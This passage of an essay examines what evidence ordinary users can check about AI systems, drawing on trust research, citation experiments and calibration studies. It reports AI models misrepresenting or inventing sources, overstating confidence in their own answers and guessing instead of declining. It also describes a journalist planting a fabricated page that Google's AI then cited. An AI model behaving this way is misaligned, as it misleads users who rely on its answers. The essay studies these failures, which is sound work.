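# What evidence about an AI system can an ordinary user actually verify

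## What a user can check and what must be taken on trust

People who use a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude see a text box and the answers. They do not see the text the model learned from, the tests its developer ran before release, the instructions a company may add to every conversation, or the servers that store what users type. Yet these largely determine how much an answer should be trusted. The same is true of a driverless taxi or an app that assesses photographs of moles, whose users can feel the ride or read the result but cannot inspect the system that produced it.

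An ordinary user has no technical training, inside access or means to run large tests, and so judges an AI system by outward signs. Trust researchers call these signs cues, meaning anything a user can notice and treat as an indication of how trustworthy the system is. Examples include references under an answer, a confident tone, a company's logo, a place in a ranking and a certificate. A cue may have nothing to do with the system's quality. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) cites a survey of 2,500 people in which web users mentioned the look of a site more often than any other cue.

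A user can verify a claim or defer to someone else's judgment of it. Verifying means checking it oneself, without taking the word of the party that makes it, as when someone asks a chatbot when the local library closes, then walks there and reads the sign on the door. Deferring means accepting a claim because a person or institution judged competent vouches for it, as when a patient relies on a diagnostic app because a medicines regulator approved it. Deferring is not a failing, since most of what anyone believes about medicine or history rests on it. Verification also covers less than it may seem to. The user who reads the library sign confirms one answer, but learns little about the accuracy of the next thousand and nothing about what the company does with the question.

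The aim is appropriate trust, which rises when the system is right or reliable and falls when it is not. Liao and Sundar adopt three more specific criteria from earlier work on automation. Trust should match how good the system is (calibration), change when the system changes (resolution), and differ between the system's strong and weak functions (specificity). Following a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is the opposite mistake. A cue that makes people trust every output more is therefore no improvement, because they reject fewer right outputs but follow more wrong ones.

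### Three kinds of quality

Economists studied markets with this problem long before chatbots existed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) recounts that Phillip Nelson sorted goods in 1970 by when the buyer learns their quality, and that Darby and Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added goods whose quality the buyer never learns. Buyers can inspect search goods before paying; *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as the example. Buyers learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by using them, but do not learn the quality of credence goods even after use. Darby and Karni's typical case was repair work, where the car runs again but its owner does not know whether it needed everything on the bill.

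One AI product can have search, experience and credence qualities. Its price and whether it accepts photographs are search qualities, which a user can check before subscribing. Whether the spreadsheet formulas it writes work is an experience quality, because the user can paste one in and see. Whether the company erases a conversation when the user presses "delete" is a credence quality, because the conversation disappears from the screen either way.

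Many answers also belong with the credence qualities. A user who asks whether a mole is harmless, or which of two pension plans is better, may never find out whether the advice was good. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe this lasting ignorance as the distinguishing feature of markets for expert services. Whether an answer is a matter of credence also depends on the user, since a dermatologist can judge the answer about the mole immediately.

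Competition may not drive out sellers who exploit such ignorance. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled a competitive market whose customers cannot assess the service they need either before or after buying it, and proved that the model has no equilibrium free of fraud. This is a reason not to rely on competition alone, though the result does not carry over directly to chatbots, since a company charging a flat monthly fee has less reason than a garage to sell unneeded work.

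### When a sign carries information

Where buyers cannot observe a quality, they need a sign of it, and the worth of the sign depends on how often bad products show it as well. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | reliable) / P(sign | unreliable)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user thinks a medical app is as likely to be reliable as not. If 90% of reliable apps and 90% of unreliable ones have a polished design, the polish should not change the user's estimate. If 90% of reliable apps but only 30% of unreliable ones have a certain certificate, seeing it should raise the odds of reliability to three to one, a probability of 75%. But if the makers of unreliable apps learn how to get the certificate, and 80% of their apps then have it, it raises the probability only to about 53%. This is gaming, which means producing a cue without the quality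 it is meant to indicate. It also harms honest makers, because their certificate becomes much weaker evidence of reliability.

Biologists and economists use the term "costly signal" for a sign that resists gaming because it is much harder for a bad animal, product or firm to produce than for a good one. Liao and Sundar apply the idea to AI and urge the industry to prefer "expensive" cues, such as full documentation, independent certification and a history of audits, over easily produced ones such as a single accuracy figure. They admit that expense may shut out small companies. Their definition of expense is also too broad, because it counts any investment a creator must make to present the cue believably. A rich company can pay for a handsome visualisation whether its product is good or poor. A certificate separates good firms from bad only if it is harder for bad firms to obtain, which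 requires the certifier to turn bad applicants away. Otherwise the scheme may even attract the firms with most to hide, which economists call adverse selection.

### Five grounds for believing an expert

Philosophers have asked the same question about people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a layperson who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and lacks the knowledge to settle the matter. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. Goldman replies that someone who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones, and lists five places to look for them:

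- the arguments that the experts give for their own view and against their rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Each has a counterpart when the "expert" is an AI system.

A chatbot's counterpart to an expert's arguments is the explanation and references that come with its answer. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the layperson can seldom judge the argument itself. But if one debater rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, that is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. A chatbot's performance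 is even weaker evidence, because language models produce fluent prose whether the content is right or wrong, and usually nobody is there to argue back. The references are the exoteric part, since the user can open the cited page.

The obvious way to seek agreement is to put the question to a second chatbot. Goldman shows with a short calculation when that helps. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. Learning of Y's belief after X's multiplies the odds on H by

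P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

How much Y's agreement with X adds depends on the probability that Y would agree if X were right, divided by the probability that Y would agree if X were wrong. If Y repeats whatever X thinks, both probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y copies X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Y's agreement adds support only if Y would sometimes have caught X's error. Chatbots from different companies have learned from much of the same public text and may share its mistakes, and an ordinary user has no way to estimate this ratio for them.

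Test scores, public rankings, audit reports and quality marks are an AI system's equivalent of credentials. Somebody else has examined the system, or has promised to, and the user sees the result.

Goldman reports a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising, so the gap does not prove that sponsors bent the results, but a reader of such a study would still want to know who paid for it. Goldman thinks information about such interests is often among the easier kinds for a layperson to get. An AI user can likewise learn that a company sells advertising or published the tests of its own product, but it is harder to tell whether that interest shaped a particular answer.

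Goldman thinks the final source of evidence, an expert's track record, may be the best. Laypeople can check some of an expert's past answers, he argues, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Likewise, the owner of a broken air conditioner cannot say how to fix it but can tell when it runs again. When thousands of answers are possible, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Laypeople can then extend their trust to people whom proven experts train or vouch for. For an AI system, the record may be public, such as a register of crashes, or it may be the user's own run of good answers, which is a small and unrepresentative sample.

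### Whether it takes an expert to use them

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) grants that people use these five criteria and that the criteria point towards reliable experts. Levy objects that when a layperson is really in doubt, using the criteria well takes the expertise that the layperson lacks.

Levy goes through the criteria a layperson might use to choose between experts and finds a problem with each. A well-prepared lobbyist will out-argue a real scientist who has no gift for debate. Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, but scientists in every field rightly depend on one another, and it takes an insider to judge how much dependence is too much in a given field. Anyone who relies on people who rate experts must decide which raters to believe. In lasting disputes, both sides have people with good credentials, and both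 have interests at stake. Climate sceptics, for example, reply to talk of oil money by pointing at research grants. Track records are limited evidence when the service is a credence good, such as car repair. A driver whose new brake pads work well has learned that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when a scientist makes judgments in a field outside their own, and Levy thinks that a layperson who judges between experts does much the same thing with less training.

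On this account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, believing a professor, for example, because they believe the university. People who start from bad sources extend their trust just as conscientiously and end up further astray, so telling them to check credentials will not help. Levy would prefer institutions that make the signals of trustworthiness match reliability, much as trade associations and stock exchanges did once buyers no longer knew their sellers in person.

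This objection defeats only part of Goldman's list. Levy's examples are mostly long-running public disputes in which one side has the money and skill to imitate expertise. Levy concedes that some records are plain for all to see, and adds that disputes of that kind tend not to last. This explains why a plain record is little use in lasting disputes, but it doesn't make such records useless elsewhere, and much of what people ask a chatbot is not in dispute. They can find out for themselves whether a formula works or whether a train runs on Sundays. Levy even remarks that anyone can tell ChatGPT working from ChatGPT breaking down. This overstates how easily users can spot failures, because the breakdown Levy has in mind is obvious nonsense or silence, and the errors that harm users most look exactly like good answers. Still, a track record survives the objection for experience qualities, as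 does the part of an argument that the user can look up.

Agreement, credentials and interests are harder for an ordinary user to check. The user cannot estimate how independent two models are, assess the examiner behind a credential, or measure how an interest affected an answer. For these criteria, Levy's objection holds against users who apply them alone, but not against users who have the help of an institution that has done this work and would suffer for doing it badly.

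Like Levy, Grundmann puts institutions first in *Experts*, but by a different argument. He gives debating skill no substantial weight as a sign of expertise and finds track records useful only in fields that make predictions laypeople can check. He argues that consensus among experts is the best general guide, but that a layperson must first know who the experts are. To identify them, he starts from trust in science as an institution, which admits people through training, open competition and mutual criticism. That trust is provisional, and evidence of fraud or of closed ranks should end it. An AI user following this advice has less to start from, because the testing and certification of AI products are new and have had little time to earn such trust.

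Even perfect records can mislead once people begin to act on them. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of scientists who estimate the bias of a coin, choosing among six possible values. Each tosses the coin once per round, sees an accurate score of everyone's past predictions, and takes advice from those with the best scores. Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who took advice ended up less accurate than scientists who relied on their own tosses, and the community became worse at recognising which of its members were accurate. This happened because scientists who guessed luckily early on drew followers, and as opinions converged, the records barely distinguished one scientist from another. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before taking advice, accuracy improved greatly. In the simulation, taking advice changes the beliefs being scored, whereas reading a table of crash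 figures does not change how the cars drive. The danger for AI users is instead that many people will adopt a product because its first users were pleased, before it has much of a record.

### From a cue to a judgment

Whether a cue helps depends on the user as well as the cue. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues describe how a user gets from cues to a judgement, using their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. They separate a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, from the trustworthiness a person perceives. Actual trustworthiness depends on what the person needs. They imagine a program that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90% accuracy, the program meets that standard only for the patient with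 light skin.

Cues connect the actual to the perceived, and four things have to go right.

The cue must be relevant, meaning that it varies with the quality in question. Accuracy on skin like the patient's own is highly relevant. Research finds that a human-like manner raises trust, but it is a poor cue because a designer can give it to any program, good or bad. Gaming makes a cue irrelevant because the cue no longer varies with the quality it used to indicate.

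Users can check evidence only if it is available to them. Knowing the make-up of the training images would help a patient with dark skin judge the melanoma program, but if the company doesn't disclose it, even a careful patient can't find it out.

A user has to notice evidence before they can check it. A company may publish the figures behind a faint link that nobody follows, and a hurried or anxious user overlooks things in plain view.

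The user must also interpret the evidence correctly and give it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople gave more weight to a few personal experiences than to large-scale tests, and others in which an early error reduced trust more than the same error later. A patient with dark skin might also see an overall accuracy of 90% and assume it applies to everyone.

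The steps form a chain, so strength in one does not make up for failure in another. A company that publishes more documentation improves availability but may not improve detection. Schlicker and colleagues built the model from older psychological theories of how people judge one another's character and did not test it as a whole, so it is more useful for identifying where a cue can fail than for predicting how often it will.

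Liao and Sundar say that people weigh evidence about an AI system carefully only when they have both the ability and the motivation, and otherwise rely on rules of thumb. For example, people may assume that a system is capable because it offers explanations, whatever the explanations contain, or trust it because it carries a sign of authority, such as a regulator's mark. Everyone needs such shortcuts, and some are sound. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if its creator uses it truthfully, it reflects a real attribute of the system, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. An honest and relevant accuracy figure can therefore still be a bad cue if those users misread it.

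Many cues, such as a colleague's recommendation or a certificate, come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, as opposed to primary cues, which come directly from the system. Secondary cues save the user work, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. A certifier may have tested for data security while the user assumes the certificate means the answers are accurate. Secondary cues can also be false. Schlicker and colleagues cite the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of deliberate deception.

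### Evidence at three levels, and four questions

If ordinary users depend this heavily on others, someone has to produce reliable evidence for them. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) observe that a user trusts both the assistant and the company behind it, and needs each to be competent and aligned with the user's interests. An assistant that is very good at booking holidays may still favour airlines that paid for preferential treatment. They propose gathering evidence at three levels.

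At the design level, the developer tests the assistant, studies how people interact with it and removes features that invite undue trust. This is not enough, because complex systems behave in ways that testers do not foresee, and even a well-made assistant passes personal information to the company. At the organisational level, the company shows how it works by publishing its risk assessments, keeping its internal testers independent of the product team and making claims precise enough for outsiders to disprove. This is also not enough, because the company has commercial aims and legitimate secrets, and the field has few settled standards for judging it. Outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and professional associations must therefore check the company's account and be able to impose consequences. They too have trouble deciding whom to hold responsible when one firm builds the underlying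 model and another sells the assistant.

Manzini and colleagues describe documentation of all this as a signal of trustworthiness but don't call it proof. Goldman's question about interests applies to them too, since all six worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, though self-serving authors would be unlikely to propose more outside oversight. A larger reservation is that much of the evidence they want is for regulators and specialists to read. This evidence would give ordinary users better grounds for deference but add little to what they can verify.

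Four questions therefore apply to any cue that an AI user might go by.

1. Can the user check it? A check may confirm a single answer and leave the system or the company as opaque as before, and a check that takes an hour is one that few people will make.
2. Can a bad system or a dishonest company game it? The test is whether they would find the cue harder to produce than a good system or an honest company would.
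3. Does it move trust appropriately? Only evidence about what people do both when the system is right and when it is wrong can answer this, because a cue that raises trust in both cases may look like a success.
4. On whom does it depend? Behind most cues stands a publisher, a tester, an auditor or a regulator, and it matters who pays them and what happens to them when they are wrong.

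## References under AI search answers

References seem to be the easiest part of an AI answer to check, because the user can click on one and read the page. They are most common in AI search, where a language model summarises web pages and links to them. Google's version, AI Overviews, appears above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries on Google in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Every Overview had at least one reference, and the median was eight.

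A reference is a good reason to trust an answer only if it leads to a page that supports the answer. Readers who never open the page may trust the answer just because it has a link.

### An experiment with bad links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. They preregistered the experiment, which means that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Every participant read answers to the same nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Li and Aral took the answers from Google's AI search and kept the wording identical for everyone. They changed only what came with it, assigning each participant at random to one of six versions:

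- a plain answer, labelled as the work of AI
- the same text laid out as an ordinary Google result and labelled as not made by AI
- an AI answer with clickable references, some of them bad
- an AI answer with coloured highlights for well-supported and doubtful statements
- an AI answer with an invented percentage of users who "found this helpful"
- an AI answer with Google's account of how its AI search works

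Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score, with the bias scale reversed. They also asked participants whether they would share the answer with a friend.

References raised trust slightly, by 0.091 points over AI answers without them, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A bad link hardly reduced that trust. People in the reference group saw some answers with only working, relevant links and others in which Li and Aral had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. They trusted the answers with a bad link 0.021 points less, a difference that could be due to chance. References also raised willingness to share by 0.121, and a bad link lowered it by only 0.008.

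Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid, but their design supports a slightly narrower claim. Only one link per answer was bad, so a participant who clicked on another would have found a sound page. Participants barely reacted to that one bad link, but they might have trusted an answer less if all its references had been invented. The margin of error also allows for a true penalty of about 0.05 points for the bad link, roughly half of what references added.

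This comparison leaves out two of the nine answers because Google's own references for them were already faulty. One was about how governments fight inflation. Google's answer included measures that fight deflation instead, such as tax cuts and higher public spending, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. References still significantly raised trust in that answer, even though it was wrong.

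Participants who had references spent about six seconds longer on each page than those who saw the plain answer, so they did not simply ignore the links. Everyone spent longest on their first page, but people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer no less than people whose first links were all good.

References had more effect on people without a college degree than on graduates, more on people outside the technology industry than on those inside it, and more on Democrats than on Republicans. In their closing discussion, Li and Aral also describe people with little experience of AI as vulnerable, but they found no significant difference by how often participants used it.

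The label mattered less than the paper's summary suggests. Participants trusted the text 0.043 points more when they thought it was an ordinary search result, but when Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, a gap that large turned up in 27% of them. The evidence was stronger for the corresponding gap in willingness to share, which was 0.141 points.

### Coloured highlights and invented percentages

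Li and Aral told participants in the highlighting group that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. They chose the passages by hand, marking claims orange when they had found conflicting evidence online. On average, participants trusted highlighted answers 0.157 points less than answers without highlighting. They trusted answers with only orange highlighting 0.338 points less than answers with both colours.

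Some of that loss of trust was deserved, because the orange passages were in dispute. Nobody saw an answer with green highlights alone, so the effect of high confidence remains unknown, although Li and Aral say that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. The warnings did not make people look harder either, since those who saw them spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw no highlights.

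The "found this helpful" figures were random numbers, between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. The low figures reduced trust by 0.213 points compared with the high ones, more than twice the effect of references. Since the figures had no connection with the answers, any change in trust they caused was a mistake. A real user can't check such a figure and must rely on the company to count honestly. Even an honest count shows only what other people liked, which is also a weakness of rankings by public vote.

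### Random citations and the people who checked

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations taken from the top results of a web search on the answer, while others saw citations from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

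Valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points. Trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, so these participants noticed bad references more than Li and Aral's participants did, perhaps because every link was wrong. One citation raised trust about as much as five.

Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their own figures make this uncertain. Subtracting one of their estimates from the other gives a gain of 0.126 points for random citations over none. That is not much larger than the estimates' standard errors of about 0.09, and they do not test the gain directly. They also analyse about 3,000 ratings as though each came from a different person, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Li and Aral's experiment is much stronger evidence that people fail to penalise bad references.

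Ding and colleagues also recorded when participants checked a citation, and found lower trust in the answers that people had checked. There are several reasons to think that people checked these answers because they already doubted them, rather than that checking made them distrust AI.

Participants chose whether to check citations, and did so for about 10% of the answers that had them. A person who finds an answer suspicious is more likely both to check it and to give it a low rating. Ding and colleagues expected people to check more when they trusted less. They started from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, and their analysis uses trust to predict checking. When they followed participants through the three questions after a check, they found no significant fall in trust, even among people whose citations were random. Checking meant only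 holding the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. The address might reveal that a page was on the wrong subject, but participants could not tell from it whether a plausible-looking page supported the answer.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to compare an answer with other sources, which fits this reading. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described reading through the results and looking further "if something seems off". In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign people to open the links, then see whether trust falls after a bad page and holds after a good one.

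If doubt does come first, people are least likely to check the errors that sound right.

### How seldom people open the links

Browsing records suggest that people rarely check the sources cited in AI search answers. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center monitor their browsing in March 2025. About 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

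The 1% figure may be slightly low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each Overview and collected the result pages in April, by which time some may have changed. Browsing records also can't show that Overviews caused the drop in other clicks, because Google displays Overviews for particular kinds of question. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so Overviews probably caused at least part of the drop.

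People open few links even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low click rates are consistent with Pew's.

Many questions don't justify the effort of checking references, so skipping them isn't always careless. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* complained that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Still, if almost nobody opens a company's references, the company is unlikely to face much backlash from users when those references are poor.

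### Checking one claim

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article, contains a simple example. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's Overview answered 1987 and linked to three pages.

A user can check whether a cited page exists by clicking the link, and all three of these pages existed. If a link is dead, the user can look up its address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy proves that the page once existed, but the absence of a copy is weaker evidence that it never did, because the archive is incomplete.

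To check whether a linked page supports the answer, the user has to read it, or at least search it for "1987". One link led to the Facebook page of Marley's daughter Cedella, who had posted photographs of a visit but no opening date. Another led to a travel blog that was inexact about the date. The third led to a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Someone who knew nothing about Jamaica could therefore find out in a few minutes that the references did not establish the answer.

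None of the three sources was good, so the user would have to look for a better one. Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening on 12 May 1986, the day after it took place on the fifth anniversary of Marley's death. A layperson can see why this is better than a travel blog, because a reporter writing the next day is unlikely to get the year wrong. But the user was not there, and is trusting the newspaper's date rather than verifying it. That trust is reasonable, since the paper had no part in producing Google's answer and its readers in Kingston could have spotted a mistake.

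Laypeople have to defer to others sooner when the subject is technical. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI models with web search a question about vitamin A in fish oil. All ten reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. A layperson can tell a health agency from a seller and should prefer the agency, but cannot judge whether the agency has read the evidence correctly. If the reference is a research paper, a layperson may not even be able to tell whether it supports the claim, because the summary may match the claim's wording even though the study tested a different dose or kind of patient.

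### How often references fail each check

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more than 220,000 web addresses cited by AI systems. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses did not open, and 3–13% had no record in the Wayback Machine and had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which search at length and write long reports, gave more references but invented a larger share of them. Giving models a tool for testing addresses reduced the share of dead links to below 1%. Companies can therefore automate the check that users find easiest, and as they do, a working link will become weaker evidence that the rest of the answer is sound.

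Knowing that a cited paper exists tells a user little about whether it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited biomedical answers from three models and found that almost all the cited papers were real. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper.

The figures for everyday search vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with all the pages its Overview cited. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The pages did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. About 5% of health claims were unsupported. The true overall rate may be lower than 11%, because the researchers could not read cited posts on social media. Counting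 every claim those posts might have supported as supported would lower the rate to about 5.3%.

Because an average Overview contains about 13 claims, an error rate of 11% per claim left 58% of Overviews with at least one unsupported claim. The start-up Oumi got a similar result when it ran 4,326 searches for the New York Times. According to the Miami Herald article, 91% of the Overviews were accurate in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October, but 56% of the accurate ones linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37%. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. If Oumi's figures are right, the answers became more accurate but harder to check, so a user who judged them by their references would have missed the improvement.

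Seo and colleagues found more failures. They asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from specialist forums, and used another model to compare 761,495 citations with the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence misrepresented the source or made a claim that was not in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% for one of Anthropic's models to 44.9% for the worst model. The questions were harder than most searches. The researchers also compared each sentence with one cited page at a time, so a claim supported by a different reference could count as a failure.

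They also used specialists' ratings to judge whether each source was suitable for its subject. A personal blog, for example, may be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. Of all citations, 27.1% were unsuitable, and the rate was nearly twice as high for subjects such as health and finance as for others. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Both measures varied more between companies than between one company's models. The choice of product therefore matters a good deal, but users can't see the difference without opening the links.

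Some of the pages that AI search engines cite are written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. Of the 19,154 cited pages their detection software could classify, it labelled about 16% as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how web pages come to appear in AI answers. Such software makes mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate. But a user who opens a cited page to check a chatbot's answer may be reading unverified text written by another AI.

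Outsiders can also write pages for AI systems to cite. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a South Dakota championship he had made up. According to the Miami Herald article, Google's AI put him at the top of its list a day later and cited his victory. The page existed and supported the answer, so a reader would have had to ask who wrote it and why to catch the trick. Google replied that most examples of this kind involve searches that people would not actually make. That is a fair point about hot-dog eating, but a company selling a product has a stronger motive than Germain had, and its customers do make the searches it would want to influence.

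## Confident wording and persuasive explanations

Readers who never open an answer's references can still judge it by cues such as how confident it sounds and how full its explanation is. These cues are easy to notice, but they are useful only if right and wrong answers differ in these ways.

### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 American adults answers from three models, all now old, to trivia questions and to multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level. Each participant saw 40 answers, most with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each was right.

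The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which users do not see. Someone with access to the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words can calculate it. If the model answers C, its confidence is how much more probability it gave to C than to A, B or D. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time with GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 78% with GPT-4o. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did much worse, at 59–60%, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

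In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra words did not help them find the mistakes. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest type contained only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People scored 54% on the same pairwise measure with long explanations and 57% with only the statement, but the researchers' analysis suggests there is no real difference between the two.

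Participants could not rely on their own knowledge either. On the multiple-choice questions, they overruled the model in 18% of cases. When they did, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time.

### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 70% confidence. If it gets 54 of the 60 right, which is 90%, it is calibrated on those. If it gets only 20 of the 40 right, its confidence in that group is 20 points too high. Researchers summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error, an average weighted by the number of answers in each group:

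calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − confidence|

The calibration error here is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. But a low error is not enough to make reported confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, yet its confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers to doubt.

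There is reason to distrust a chatbot's reply when a user asks how sure it is. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six freely downloadable models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four possible answers, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as the user's. The models' stated confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and by the equivalent of 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". Because the researchers tested all four options, most of the answers were wrong, and the extra confidence widened the gap between stated confidence and how often the answers were correct.

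Another, larger problem arises when developers take a model trained to predict text and train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In the six models, that further training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but increased the calibration error by 13.1 points. The version people chat with is therefore right more often, but its confidence is a less reliable sign of whether an answer is correct.

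Users can apply the researchers' remedy by pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion and asking how likely it is to be right. This improved calibration in the experiment, but it may do little for the best chatbots. None of the six models tested was a leading commercial one, and in the largest, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap in stated confidence was less than 3 points.

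An AI system's stated confidence is also a poor guide for experienced people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams that each included two AI systems. On some questions, the humans answered first, then saw each system's answer, confidence percentage and short explanation, and could change their minds. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Across the tournament, when the humans and an AI system disagreed, using the system's stated confidence to decide who was right was hardly better than tossing a coin.

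### How often models guess

When a model cannot answer a question correctly, it can say so or give a wrong answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer in such cases. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It argued that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question, since a wrong guess loses nothing.

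Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly or declined. In autumn 2026, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, although the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for factual knowledge.

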